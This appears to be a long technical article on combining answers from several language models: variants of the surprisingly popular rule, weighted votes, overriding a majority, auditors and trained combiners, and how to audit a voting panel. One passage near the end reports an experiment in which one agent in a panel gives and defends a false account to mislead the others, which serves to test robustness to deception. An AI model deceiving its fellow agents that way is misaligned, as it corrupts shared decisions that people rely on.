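Ai and colleagues calculate the predictions from the models' answers to a large set of questions, rather than asking the models for them. This requires no answer key. If model 1 has chosen option A, they look at how often model 2 chose A on the questions where model 1 did. They shuffle the options so that each letter is equally likely to be right. They also assume that every model does at least as well as guessing and that the models err independently.

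Under these assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule should do worse than a majority vote. Before anyone votes, each of the K options has the same expected share, 1/K, so the most common answer also exceeds its expected share by the most. The rule instead updates the expected shares based on the votes. When a model chooses A, we should expect more of the other models to choose A, especially if that model is accurate. The rule subtracts this expected support, so it discounts the votes of the most accurate models the most.

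The inverse rule, which Ai and colleagues call Inverse Surprising Popularity, calculates how the others would be expected to vote if each model had given a *different* answer. For two options, their definitions turn both rules into weighted votes. Let a be twice a model's accuracy minus one, and ā the average of this number over the other models. The weight of the model's vote is

1 − aā under the surprisingly popular rule, and 1 + aā under the inverse rule.

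In one example, two models are always right and two guess. The surprisingly popular rule gives each perfect model a weight of 0.67 and each guesser 1, while the inverse rule gives each perfect model 1.33 and each guesser 1. On a quarter of questions, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the guessers' answer, the inverse rule picks the perfect models' answer, and a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right half of the time. Overall accuracy is 75% for the surprisingly popular rule, 100% for the inverse rule and 87.5% for the majority vote.

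Ai and colleagues prove that the inverse rule ranks first, the majority vote second and the surprisingly popular rule third on the right answer's expected lead over its benchmark. A larger expected lead does not guarantee a higher chance of winning, but the rules ranked in the same order on accuracy in their simulation. With four independent models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the inverse rule scored 90.5%, the majority vote 85.1% and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

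All of that difference comes from ties. The weights under the inverse rule lie between 1 and 2, so one model can never outweigh three. The surprisingly popular rule cannot overturn a 3–1 vote under these assumptions either. With three or five models and two options there are no ties, and the formula implies that the inverse rule always returns the majority's answer. The inverse rule is a good way to break ties in a small panel, but it cannot overturn the majority when only one model is right.

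Ai and colleagues tested 16 panels of four models on three real datasets. The original surprisingly popular rule did worse than the majority vote for all 16 panels on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. On UltraFeedback, where the task is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, it did better than the majority vote for 15 of the 16, often by nearly as much as the inverse rule did. One panel scored 68.0% with a majority vote and 70.8% with either of the other two rules.

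The theory cannot explain this, because on two-option questions the two rules should break ties in opposite directions. A likely reason is that some models tend to choose options in certain positions. On another two-option dataset, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time. Predictions estimated from past answers reflect this bias, so the surprisingly popular rule discounts votes that a model would have cast regardless of the question, much as it discounts votes from people who say Philadelphia because they have heard of it.

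### Optimal weights for many options

If the models' accuracies are known, a better rule exists. For two options it is the vote weighted by log-odds. Ai and colleagues extend it to K options by giving a model with accuracy x the weight

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero. A model that is right 40% of the time gets ln 2 = 0.69, even though most of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 3.30. Models that are right 60% of the time get 1.50 each, so three of them outweigh it if they agree. With two options it would take six, because all wrong votes go to the same answer.

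Without an answer key, the team has to estimate the models' accuracies from their votes. One of its methods finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees. The other uses the inverse rule's answers as a provisional key. Like other methods that work without a key, both can count a shared error as a correct answer.

The table shows results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The task in ARMMAN is to predict whether mothers in an Indian health programme will listen to their next recorded call.

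| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

On MMLU, the weighted vote corrected 1,821 of the majority's errors and introduced 659 new ones. It helped most on 13,886 questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the weighted vote on 24.8%. The weighted vote therefore recovered some correct minority answers but still got most of these questions wrong.

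Some of the largest gains came from ignoring most of the panel. In one ARMMAN panel, the weights raised accuracy from 70.1% to 84.30%, and the weighted vote scored the same 84.30% in every other panel that included both GPT-3.5 and Phi-4. The weighted vote probably matched Phi-4's answer every time, so the other models could never outvote Phi-4, even when they were right.

### Why the three studies differ

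All three studies found that the original rule does not reliably beat a majority vote among language models, but they obtained their predictions differently. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked the models to predict how others would answer each question, and Bayesian truth serum also relies on voters' own predictions. Ai and colleagues calculated predictions from answers to many questions. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can foresee that a question about the capital will mislead other people, but a calculation from past answers can't, because it gives the same prediction whenever a model chooses the same letter. The calculation captures the models' accuracy and habits, so the gains from the inverse rule and the weights are not evidence that models can foresee one another's mistakes.

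The two inverse rules differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer, a rule that is right mainly when the models are nearly always wrong. Ai and colleagues' inverse rule changes only the expected votes and usually agrees with the majority. It is useful when the models are better than chance and some are better than others.

A closer test of the original idea would have each model answer a question and then predict the votes of the other models on its own panel. The questions should include many that mislead the majority, but they should not be chosen because nearly every model fails them. The rule is also more likely to work when some voters have evidence that the others lack, such as judges who have read different documents. A judge whose document contradicts the common view could vote against it and correctly predict that most of the panel will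 support it.

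## When overturning the majority helps

The surprisingly popular rule and its variants use only votes and predictions of votes. A system can instead collect more evidence about the question and replace the majority's answer if that evidence favours another one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls this replacement an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. It can also swap one wrong answer for another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

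### When an override pays

If a method makes R rescues and D regressions on N questions, accuracy changes by

(R − D) / N.

Suppose a method overrides the majority on ten of 100 questions. It corrects four wrong answers, spoils three right ones and replaces three wrong answers with other wrong answers. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, the same gain as from a method that corrects one wrong answer and spoils none. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how many right answers a method spoils.

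For a single question, let m be the probability that the majority's answer is right and a the probability that the alternative is right, given all the information available to the system. Overriding the majority changes expected accuracy by a − m, so it helps only if a is greater than m. With two options, the alternative must therefore have more than a 50% chance of being right. With more options, both answers can be wrong, so a lower chance can be enough. If the majority's answer has a 20% chance of being right and the alternative 30%, overriding helps even though the alternative is probably wrong.

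The existence of a minority is not enough to meet this condition. In the two-to-one splits that He and colleagues studied, the dissenter was right about a quarter of the time. By their count, always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. A useful rule has to find the smaller set of questions on which the minority is more likely to be right than the majority.

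The overall accuracy of a verifier, a model that checks answers, doesn't determine whether it helps by overturning the majority. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one of seven votes on whether an answer was right with a verifier's verdict. This can change the outcome only when the vote is split four to three, where a right verdict can overturn a wrong majority and a wrong verdict can overturn a right one. The result therefore depends on how often the majority is right or wrong in these close votes, and how accurate the verifier is in each case. On close votes, one pairing of models gained 24.2 points, but lost 11.2 with their roles reversed. The loss shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.9 points when the votes were for the answers themselves and the most common answer won.

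### More reasoning, programs or a second model

Ma and Zhang compared three sources of new evidence on 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests, using three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Each model's starting answer was a majority vote over 16 responses. On average, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. Choosing a right response whenever there was one would therefore have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points and corrected 43% of the vote's errors. Correcting the rest required a new answer.

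To look for one, they collected eight more answers to each question and overrode the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. The extra answers came from further reasoning by the same model, from programs it wrote, or from a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each level of required agreement.

| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
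|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| A more accurate model | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| A less accurate model | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. In 60% of the cases where the vote was wrong, the eight new answers were too scattered to override it, and in 31%, at least five of them repeated the same wrong answer.

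The programs added the result of an actual computation, which the vote lacked. The model was prompted to write code that calculated the answer, for example by exhaustive search or exact arithmetic, rather than code that printed an answer it had already worked out. Requiring five of the eight programs to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Raising the requirement to six reduced rescues only slightly, to 2.59, and eliminated regressions.

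A separate test with gpt-oss-20b suggests that running the code mattered. Executing the model's programs produced 15 overrides, on five distinct questions, and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model predicted the output of the same programs without running them, there were no overrides. But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, and eight programs can all be based on the same misreading of the question. A program's output is therefore weaker evidence than the crashing input in the code-review example.

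Programs also failed often. When the vote was wrong and an override required all eight programs to agree, two thirds of cases had too few usable outputs.

Requiring more answers to agree always reduces the number of overrides, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones more reliable. With a more accurate second model, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven answers had to agree, and 54% were when all eight had to. The 54% figure comes from only five distinct questions, so it is weak evidence that unanimity is worse, but it doesn't support assuming that unanimity is safer.

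### Using the stronger model alone

The largest gains in the table came from using a more accurate second model, so Ma and Zhang tested whether the first model's vote still helped. They compared the combined system, which used 16 responses from the weaker model and eight from the stronger one, with a plain majority vote by the stronger model. The table gives results for when five of eight answers had to agree.

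| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model alone | Combined | Stronger model, 8 responses | Stronger model, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 84.2% |

In the second row, overriding raised accuracy by 14 points, but a vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B responses alone was slightly more accurate than the combination with R1-8B. The 16 extra responses took computing time and only gave the system a worse answer to fall back on. In the third row, where the models were closer in ability, the combination was ahead by about two points, which could be due to chance.

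These results favour using the most accurate model available before building an override system around a weaker one. As with the nine judges, finding the most accurate model requires questions with known answers. Ma and Zhang also tested only contest mathematics. They chose the 150 questions from a pool of 183 after results for all 183 were available, but the gain from programs was almost the same on the full pool.

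### Asking the same model in a different way

Without a better model, a system can try to get more varied evidence from the one it has. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) took 24 ordinary samples and compared the majority's answer with the runner-up. They then collected two more sets of answers from the same model. For one set, they had the model first state what the question was asking and which quantities it involved. For the other, they gave it an interpretation taken from one of the competing answers and had it solve the problem again, treating that interpretation as a hypothesis.

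Let b₁ and b₂ be the ordinary votes for the majority's answer and the runner-up, f₁ and f₂ their counts in the first new set, and g₁ and g₂ their counts in the second. ARBITER chooses the runner-up if

ln((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r ln((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + s ln((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1))

is above zero. The factors r and s are the shares of each new set that went to either of the two answers, so a source counts for less when its answers are scattered.

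In one example, the ordinary vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer. The right answer led 13 to 8 in the first new set, which had 24 attempts, and 4 to 0 in the second, which had four guided solutions. The formula's terms for the three sources are −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, which add up to 0.66, so the right answer wins. The guided solutions decided this case, because a lead of 4 to 0 gives a larger ratio than one of 18 to 4 once the formula adds one to every count. Cai and colleagues deliberately treat each source as one opinion, whatever its size, because samples from the same model can repeat the same mistake. But the new evidence also comes from that model, and they acknowledge that the rule can count a shared mistake more than once.

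Cai and colleagues tested three small models on three mathematics benchmarks. Of 168 overrides of the majority answer, 78 corrected a wrong answer, 35 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 55 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267, or 0.7 percentage points. This fits Ma and Zhang's finding that more reasoning by the same model adds little. The best result was for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. Adding more ordinary samples to the vote would probably not have matched this gain, since going from 24 to 56 samples on grade-school problems left accuracy unchanged for one model and lowered it slightly for the other two.

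Cai and colleagues had first tried more than a dozen other methods, many of them on the same grade-school test questions, and most made the vote less accurate. When they had Qwen3-4B review its solutions before voting, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.1%. When they had it choose between competing groups of solutions based on summaries, it overrode the vote 42 times, correcting seven wrong answers and replacing 29 correct answers with wrong ones.

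### Learning from the record of a debate

Minority Sentinel, the system that He and colleagues built, uses evidence from the debate that precedes the vote. For each of the 686 two-to-one splits, it computes 22 features. Ten describe the models' behaviour, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, and eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each side's reasoning. LightGBM, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, then estimates the probability that the dissenter is right. The system overrides the majority if this probability exceeds a threshold.

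He et al. report 39 rescues, in which the system overturned a wrong majority in favor of a correct minority, and nine regressions, in which it did the reverse. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points over all 1,754 questions. The system left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. Eleven of the rescues and none of the regressions were on grade-school mathematics questions, perhaps because a dissenter who points out an arithmetic error leaves clear evidence in the record.

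The reported gain is probably too high because the team chose the thresholds using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. They trained LightGBM properly, predicting each question with a version that had not seen it. But for each of the six benchmarks, they then tried 91 thresholds on those predictions and kept the one that gave the largest gain. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain falls to 1.1 points, and that threshold was also chosen as the best of the 91 on the data used for scoring.

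For the same reason, the positive results on all six benchmarks are less impressive than they look. A search that can pick a threshold high enough to allow almost no overrides will rarely lose to the majority vote. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, the chosen threshold of 0.94 allowed only one override, which was correct. The team repeated the process with 20 random seeds, but this repeated the tuning as well. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting on the smaller benchmarks.

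Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, avoided this problem by tuning their method on half of their data and testing it on the other half. The method favours answers whose supporting samples have similar activity inside the model, information that a count of answers leaves out. On questions where the samples disagreed, it beat the plain vote by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, depending on the model.

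### Does the override need to stand outside language models?

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each full debate and pick an answer. GPT-4o recovered 70 of the 175 correct minorities, far more than Minority Sentinel, but it also overrode the majority in 94 other cases, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. They conclude that a language model shares the debaters' blind spots, and that Minority Sentinel works because it judges patterns of behaviour from outside.

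He and colleagues may have made the judge look worse than it was, because they counted every override to a wrong answer as a regression, even if the majority's answer was also wrong. If at least 25 of the 94 regressions replaced one wrong answer with another, the judge raised accuracy.

Minority Sentinel also depends on GPT-4o for eight of its features, though without them it still made 32 rescues and seven regressions, a gain of 1.4 points. But the feature that best separated right dissenters from wrong ones was the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides. Used alone with a tuned threshold, it produced seven rescues and three regressions. So GPT-4o's opinion helped when the system acted on it only in the clearest cases. The judge had no such threshold and no training examples, so it may have failed more because it overrode the majority too readily than because it is a language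 model.

A stronger judge does not reliably solve the problem either. When Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b choose among the leading answers from R1-8B, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another.

The judge's results also show why a recovery rate alone isn't enough to tell whether overturning the majority helps. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that read several agents' reasoning recovered between 22% and 41% of the right answers that a vote would have discarded. GPT-4o's rate in the debates was within that range, at 40%. But *PoTRE* measured its rate only on questions where the majority was wrong, so it couldn't count cases where the model replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

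### Auditing the point where agents diverge

Choosing the best of several long solutions is hard, partly because most of their text may be the same. AgentAuditor, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, narrows the comparison to the points where the solutions diverge. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree, so that the agents share a path until they disagree. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the question, the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.

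In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni, and the agents must work out how many pizzas to buy. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, which makes a correct conversion impossible. Another counts seven friends instead of six. Each error is easy to see at the step where the agents' reasoning diverges, but a vote counts only the final answers.

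The developers also trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the known correct answer. They included both popular and unpopular correct branches so that the auditor could not succeed by always following or always opposing the majority. On grade-school problems, the trained auditor recovered 65.4% of correct minorities and kept 97.3% of correct majorities. A language-model judge that read the full solutions recovered 6.7% and kept 89.6%.

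These two rates determine when a method pays. Take the questions on which either the majority or an outvoted minority is right, and let x be the share on which it is the minority. If the method recovers a share c of correct minorities and keeps a share k of right majorities, it raises accuracy when cx is greater than (1 − k)(1 − x), which means that

x > (1 − k) / (1 − k + c).

On these problems, the auditor would help only if x, the share of these majorities that are wrong, were above 4%. The judge would help only if x were above 61%.

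The developers also tested AgentAuditor with three agents on two sets of factual questions. The table shows the results per 100 questions on which the agents disagreed. The regressions are calculated from the published override rates and accuracies.

| Questions | Method | Overrides | Rescues | Regressions | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Trained auditor | 50.3 | 13.0 | 5.7 | 31.7 |
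| MuSiQue | Judge | 49.2 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 28.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trained auditor | 25.6 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| TriviaQA | Judge | 45.7 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 15.9 |

On MuSiQue, only about a quarter of the auditor's overrides led to a right answer, but accuracy still rose because the majority had been right even less often on those questions. Some of those questions had no real majority, since three agents can give three different answers. On TriviaQA, the judge made more rescues than the auditor but even more regressions, and it lowered accuracy.

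Across all questions, including those on which the agents agreed, the trained auditor gained 4.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.5 on TriviaQA. An untrained auditor gained 2.5 and 1.1, so part of the improvement came from training on known answers. Neither version could correct most of the majority's errors, because AgentAuditor can only choose among existing answers, and no agent had the right answer in 83% of those errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

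### Training a model to combine solutions

A model that reads several solutions can also write a new one. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) used only prompting: they showed a model three of its own solutions and asked it to solve the problem again. On mathematics and exam questions, this did about as well as a majority vote over four samples. The method also works for essays and code, where there may be no matching answers to count.

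Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to read a problem and eight solutions, then write a final solution. Its instructions say that any, all or none of the eight may be correct. During training, it earned a reward whenever its answer matched the known one. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and tested the trained model on four sets of 30 contest problems. When Qwen3-1.7B itself wrote the eight solutions, the averages were as follows.

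| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 33.0% |
| Highest-scoring solution, according to a 72-billion-parameter scoring model | 37.1% |
| Untrained model combining the solutions | 41.5% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% |
| Trained model combining the solutions | 46.5% |
| At least one solution right | 54.7% |

The scoring model and the untrained combiner both read the full solutions and still did worse than the majority vote, so access to the reasoning was not enough to beat it.

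Accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on cases in which the majority was wrong, average accuracy was 41.7%, barely better than without training. They had expected rewards to be too rare in such cases for the model to learn much. Such cases also don't teach a model when to keep the majority's answer. Adding one case with a right majority for every 20 with a wrong one raised accuracy to 45.7%, and adding one for every two gave the 46.5% in the table. Using all the available cases, most of which had right majorities, lowered accuracy to 43.0%.

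The combiner can produce an answer that none of the solutions contains, so it is not limited by coverage. On one geometry problem, all eight solutions were wrong, but the combiner calculated an area of 507√3, which gave the right answer of 510. Its written reasoning includes a possible switch to 508, an answer from one of the solutions, before ending on 510. Zhao and colleagues do not report rescues and regressions, but the combiner's advantage over voting was largest when the leading answer had few votes, and it had almost none when the leading answer had many.

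Using a stronger model again helped more than combining answers better. A single sample from Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, was right 57.8% of the time on these contests, compared with 46.5% for the trained combiner using eight solutions from the smaller model. But the small combiner still improved on the larger model's vote. With eight solutions from Qwen3-8B, a majority vote was right 65.3% of the time and the trained combiner 68.9%, although the combiner was built on a model that solved only a third of the problems by itself.

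## How to test whether a vote discards correct minorities

Published rates of rescue and regression vary too much between models and tasks to show how often a given panel's vote discards a right answer. The panel's owner can measure this by following the steps below in order, using at least a few hundred past items whose answers are known.

### Keep every vote and its reasons

Many systems store only the winning answer. An audit also needs each voter's answer and written reasons, the documents and tool results it was given, the order of any options, and a record of any output the program failed to read. If the voters discuss the question, the system should record a private vote from each of them beforehand and another vote after each round.

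Repeating the whole vote on some items also helps, because a right answer that loses one vote may win the next. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, compared pairs of 50-sample votes by GPT-4.1 mini. The winning answer differed in 40% of pairs on GPQA Diamond and 82% on AIME problems, although chance may not explain all of these differences.

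### Sort the failures into three kinds

The first step is to check, for each item the vote got wrong, whether any voter gave the right answer. If one did, the right answer was outvoted, and a different voting rule could have chosen it. Asking that voter the same question several more times shows whether it was just lucky.

If no voter was right, a tester can give a fresh judge everything the voters saw between them, but none of their votes. If this judge is usually right, the voters had the evidence but didn't use it, and the panel needs to share evidence before voting. If the judge is wrong too, the right answer was absent, and the panel needs a better model or new information.

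Ma and Zhang put 150 questions to three models and estimated that the right answer was outvoted in 43% of failures. Even with that much data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% to 56%.

Evidence can also go unused when a model reads the voters' answers and writes the final one. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave such a model different inputs on two sets of questions that require combining several documents. On FRAMES, the model was right 47.2% of the time with only the candidate answers, 65.6% with only the original evidence and 65.7% with both. On MultiHopRAG, it was right 74.7% of the time with only the candidate answers and 91.0% with only the evidence, but 80.7% with both, so the candidate answers led it away from evidence it had been given.

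### Plot accuracy against the number of votes

This curve can be drawn from the stored votes by taking many random subsets of one, three, five or more votes on each question and recording how often the majority is right at each subset size. If 12 of 32 stored votes on a yes-or-no question are right, a single vote is right 37.5% of the time, a majority of five 26.1% and a majority of nine 18.0%. Subsets should be much smaller than the full set of stored votes, because a subset of all 32 always gives the same result.

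It helps to plot one line per question as well as the average, because the average can rise while most of the lines fall, as Bahuguna found on GPQA. If the questions with falling lines share a recognisable feature, such as a topic or a misleading phrase, the system can handle that kind of question differently.

### Measure error correlation within bands of difficulty

An evaluator can allow for items that every judge finds hard by sorting the whole set into bands of similar difficulty and comparing the judges within each band.

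*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used a permutation test to check whether judges' errors were correlated beyond what difficulty would explain. The test shuffled each judge's right and wrong verdicts separately within each of three difficulty bands. This kept each judge's error rate in the band but broke any link between judges' errors there. Across 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation was 0.06, which is what the measured differences in difficulty would produce alone. The real correlation was 0.391, and no shuffle reached it. The effective number of votes, which is calculated from this correlation, stabilized after about 200 items.

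The measure of difficulty must come from outside the panel, for example from disagreement among people or the errors of other models. If the panel's own errors were used to group items by difficulty, one band might contain only items that exactly three of the nine judges got wrong. Within that band, one judge's error makes another's less likely, so the correlation between judges' errors is negative on average even if the judges share many mistakes.

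A simpler measure is the share of the better judge's errors on which a second judge disagrees. If the better judge is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items and both are wrong on 6%, the second judge disagrees with the first one's errors on 4% of items, or 40% of those errors. For pairs of models judging false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that this share averaged 39% with one type of probe for reading the models' verdicts and 43% with another.

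### Separate favoured answers from linked errors

Zhang and colleagues separate two reasons why one model's samples can agree on a wrong answer in a vote. The model may give that answer most of the time, even when its samples are independent. Or the samples in one vote may be linked, so that they agree more than the model's usual distribution of answers to that question would predict.

Let α be the share of samples in a vote that match its leading answer. Zhang and colleagues average α over the votes whose leading answer is wrong, and divide by the share that each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly:

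Γ = (mean α) / ((1 − p) / (C − 1)),

where p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of options. Next, they estimate the model's preferences on each question from its other votes, leaving out the vote under test. They simulate votes made of independent samples with those preferences, keep the simulated votes that come out wrong, and calculate the same index. The ratio

φ = Γ(simulated) / Γ(observed)

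is the share of the observed agreement that the favoured answers alone reproduce.

GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions correctly in 47.4% of single samples, so each of the three wrong options would receive 17.5% if the errors were spread evenly. In the votes it got wrong, the leading answer received about 87% of the samples (Γ = 4.94), compared with about 79% in the simulation (Γ = 4.51). The value of φ is 0.915.

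| Models | φ on GPQA Diamond | φ on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, three sizes | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

Values slightly above 1 arise because the method estimates each preference from only a few other votes, which exaggerates it.

The GPT-4.1 and open-weight samples were collected differently, so comparing them does not establish that GPT-4.1's errors are linked in a way that the open-weight models' errors are not. Zhang and colleagues sampled the open-weight models with one fixed set-up, while the GPT-4.1 samples came from Ding's study, whose 53 participants wrote their own prompts. If different prompts favour different wrong answers, samples within a vote will agree more than the other votes predict. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from vote to vote in their simulation, it produced even more agreement on AIME than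 the real data showed.

Samples taken with a fixed prompt and fixed weights are independent, so φ should be close to 1. In an audit, a much lower value suggests that something changed between votes, such as the prompt or the model version. A value near 1 does not mean that agreement can be trusted. When Gemma 4 31B's vote was wrong on GPQA, about 93% of its samples agreed on average, and the model's preference for certain answers accounted for all of that agreement.

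### Plant a decisive fact

Past items may include few cases where one voter held decisive evidence, so an auditor has to create some. The auditor can choose items where the shared material points to the wrong verdict and one further fact reverses it. One judge gets the whole fact, whereas in HiddenBench several agents each hold a piece of the evidence. With a panel of five, each item needs four versions.

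| Version | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No judge has the fact | How often is the panel right anyway? |
| One judge has it, each of the five in turn | Does a lone fact change the verdict? |
| A single judge, working alone, has everything | Is the fact enough to settle the item? |
| One judge has a false fact, each of the five in turn | Does the system accept any dissent? |

The first version matters because models can give the right verdict without the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small judge received only passages written for other claims. It still reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts were correct.

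Giving the fact to one judge at a time shows whether the fact's influence depends on who has it. If the panel reaches the right verdict on 32 of 40 items when its strongest judge has the fact, but on only 9 when its weakest judge does, the verdict depends at least as much on which judge has the fact as on the fact itself.

The system must be able to check the false fact, because no system can handle both a true report and a false one correctly if it has no way to tell them apart. In code review, the true report could name an input that crashes the program, and the false report an input that runs normally. The test should score the two versions as a pair and count a success only if the system gets both right. A system that always trusts the dissenter and one that always ignores it would each get half of the verdicts right, but neither would get any pair right.

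A plain vote without discussion will nearly always fail the true version, because the other four judges have only the misleading material. The test is more informative for systems that include discussion, checking or overrides.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Five copies of a model each saw part of a story in which people moved an object from place to place, and the copies had to work out where it ended up. Two of the five had seen the last move. In half of the runs, one of these two gave a false account and defended it, while the other stayed honest. The team used 120 stories with each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5.

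Excluding the agent that sometimes lied, a majority of agents found the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the deceptive ones. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones, so a test with only true facts would have ranked it first.

The agents voted before reading one another's testimony, after reading it, and after each of three rounds of discussion. About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceptive runs existed before the discussion began. The final votes alone would have made the discussion seem responsible for the whole gap.

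In a further test, the agent that sometimes lied left before the discussion. When a blank message replaced its testimony, the other GPT-5.5 agents still found the right place in 93 of 120 stories. With the false testimony, their success rate was 47 percentage points lower, so the lie caused the drop rather than the loss of a witness.

An audit should also count undecided panels separately from wrong ones. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own to the deceptive runs, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too, so more panels ended without a majority.

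### An invented audit of 1,000 items

Suppose five judges have voted on 1,000 items with known answers, and the plain vote was right on 820.

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Vote right | 820 |
| Right answer outvoted | 70 |
| Evidence present but unused | 30 |
| Right answer absent | 80 |

Choosing better among the existing answers could add at most seven percentage points to accuracy, and sharing evidence might add another three. The owner tries an override rule, which changes 25 verdicts. It corrects 12 wrong verdicts, makes five correct ones wrong, and replaces one wrong answer with another in the remaining eight. Accuracy rises from 82.0% to 82.7%.

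The standard check for such a gain is McNemar's exact test. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the items on which one method is right and the other wrong. Here there are 17. If the rule had no real advantage, each would be equally likely to be a rescue or a regression, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 12 rescues would be

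(6,188 + 2,380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 2¹⁷ = 0.072.

A worthless rule would be as likely to produce at least 12 regressions as at least 12 rescues, so the two-sided p-value is 0.14. Such a rule would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. With 13 rescues and four regressions, p would be 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

A p-value of 0.14 leaves open whether the rule helps. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. If the true ratio of rescues to regressions is 12 to 5, an audit needs about 45 rescues and regressions combined for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the observed rate, that takes about 2,600 items in all. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a similar figure of 40 to 50 such cases for its own comparisons.

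Both rules must be scored on the same items. Across 40 model comparisons, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test was typically 2.15 times as efficient as a formula that treats the two sets of results as separate samples. Repeated runs of one question do not count as separate items. If the 12 rescues came from running four questions three times each, the evidence would be much weaker than the calculation suggests. Ma and Zhang therefore kept all the results for a question together when calculating confidence intervals.

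The calculation also assumes that the owner chose the rule before seeing these items. Suppose the owner had tried 20 worthless rules, each of which independently produced 17 rescues and regressions in total. The chance that at least one rule made 12 or more rescues would be 1 − (1 − 0.072)²⁰, about 77%. The owner should therefore choose thresholds, weights and prompts on one set of items and run the final rule once on another. Different versions of the same question belong in the same set.

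### Compare the rule with cheaper alternatives

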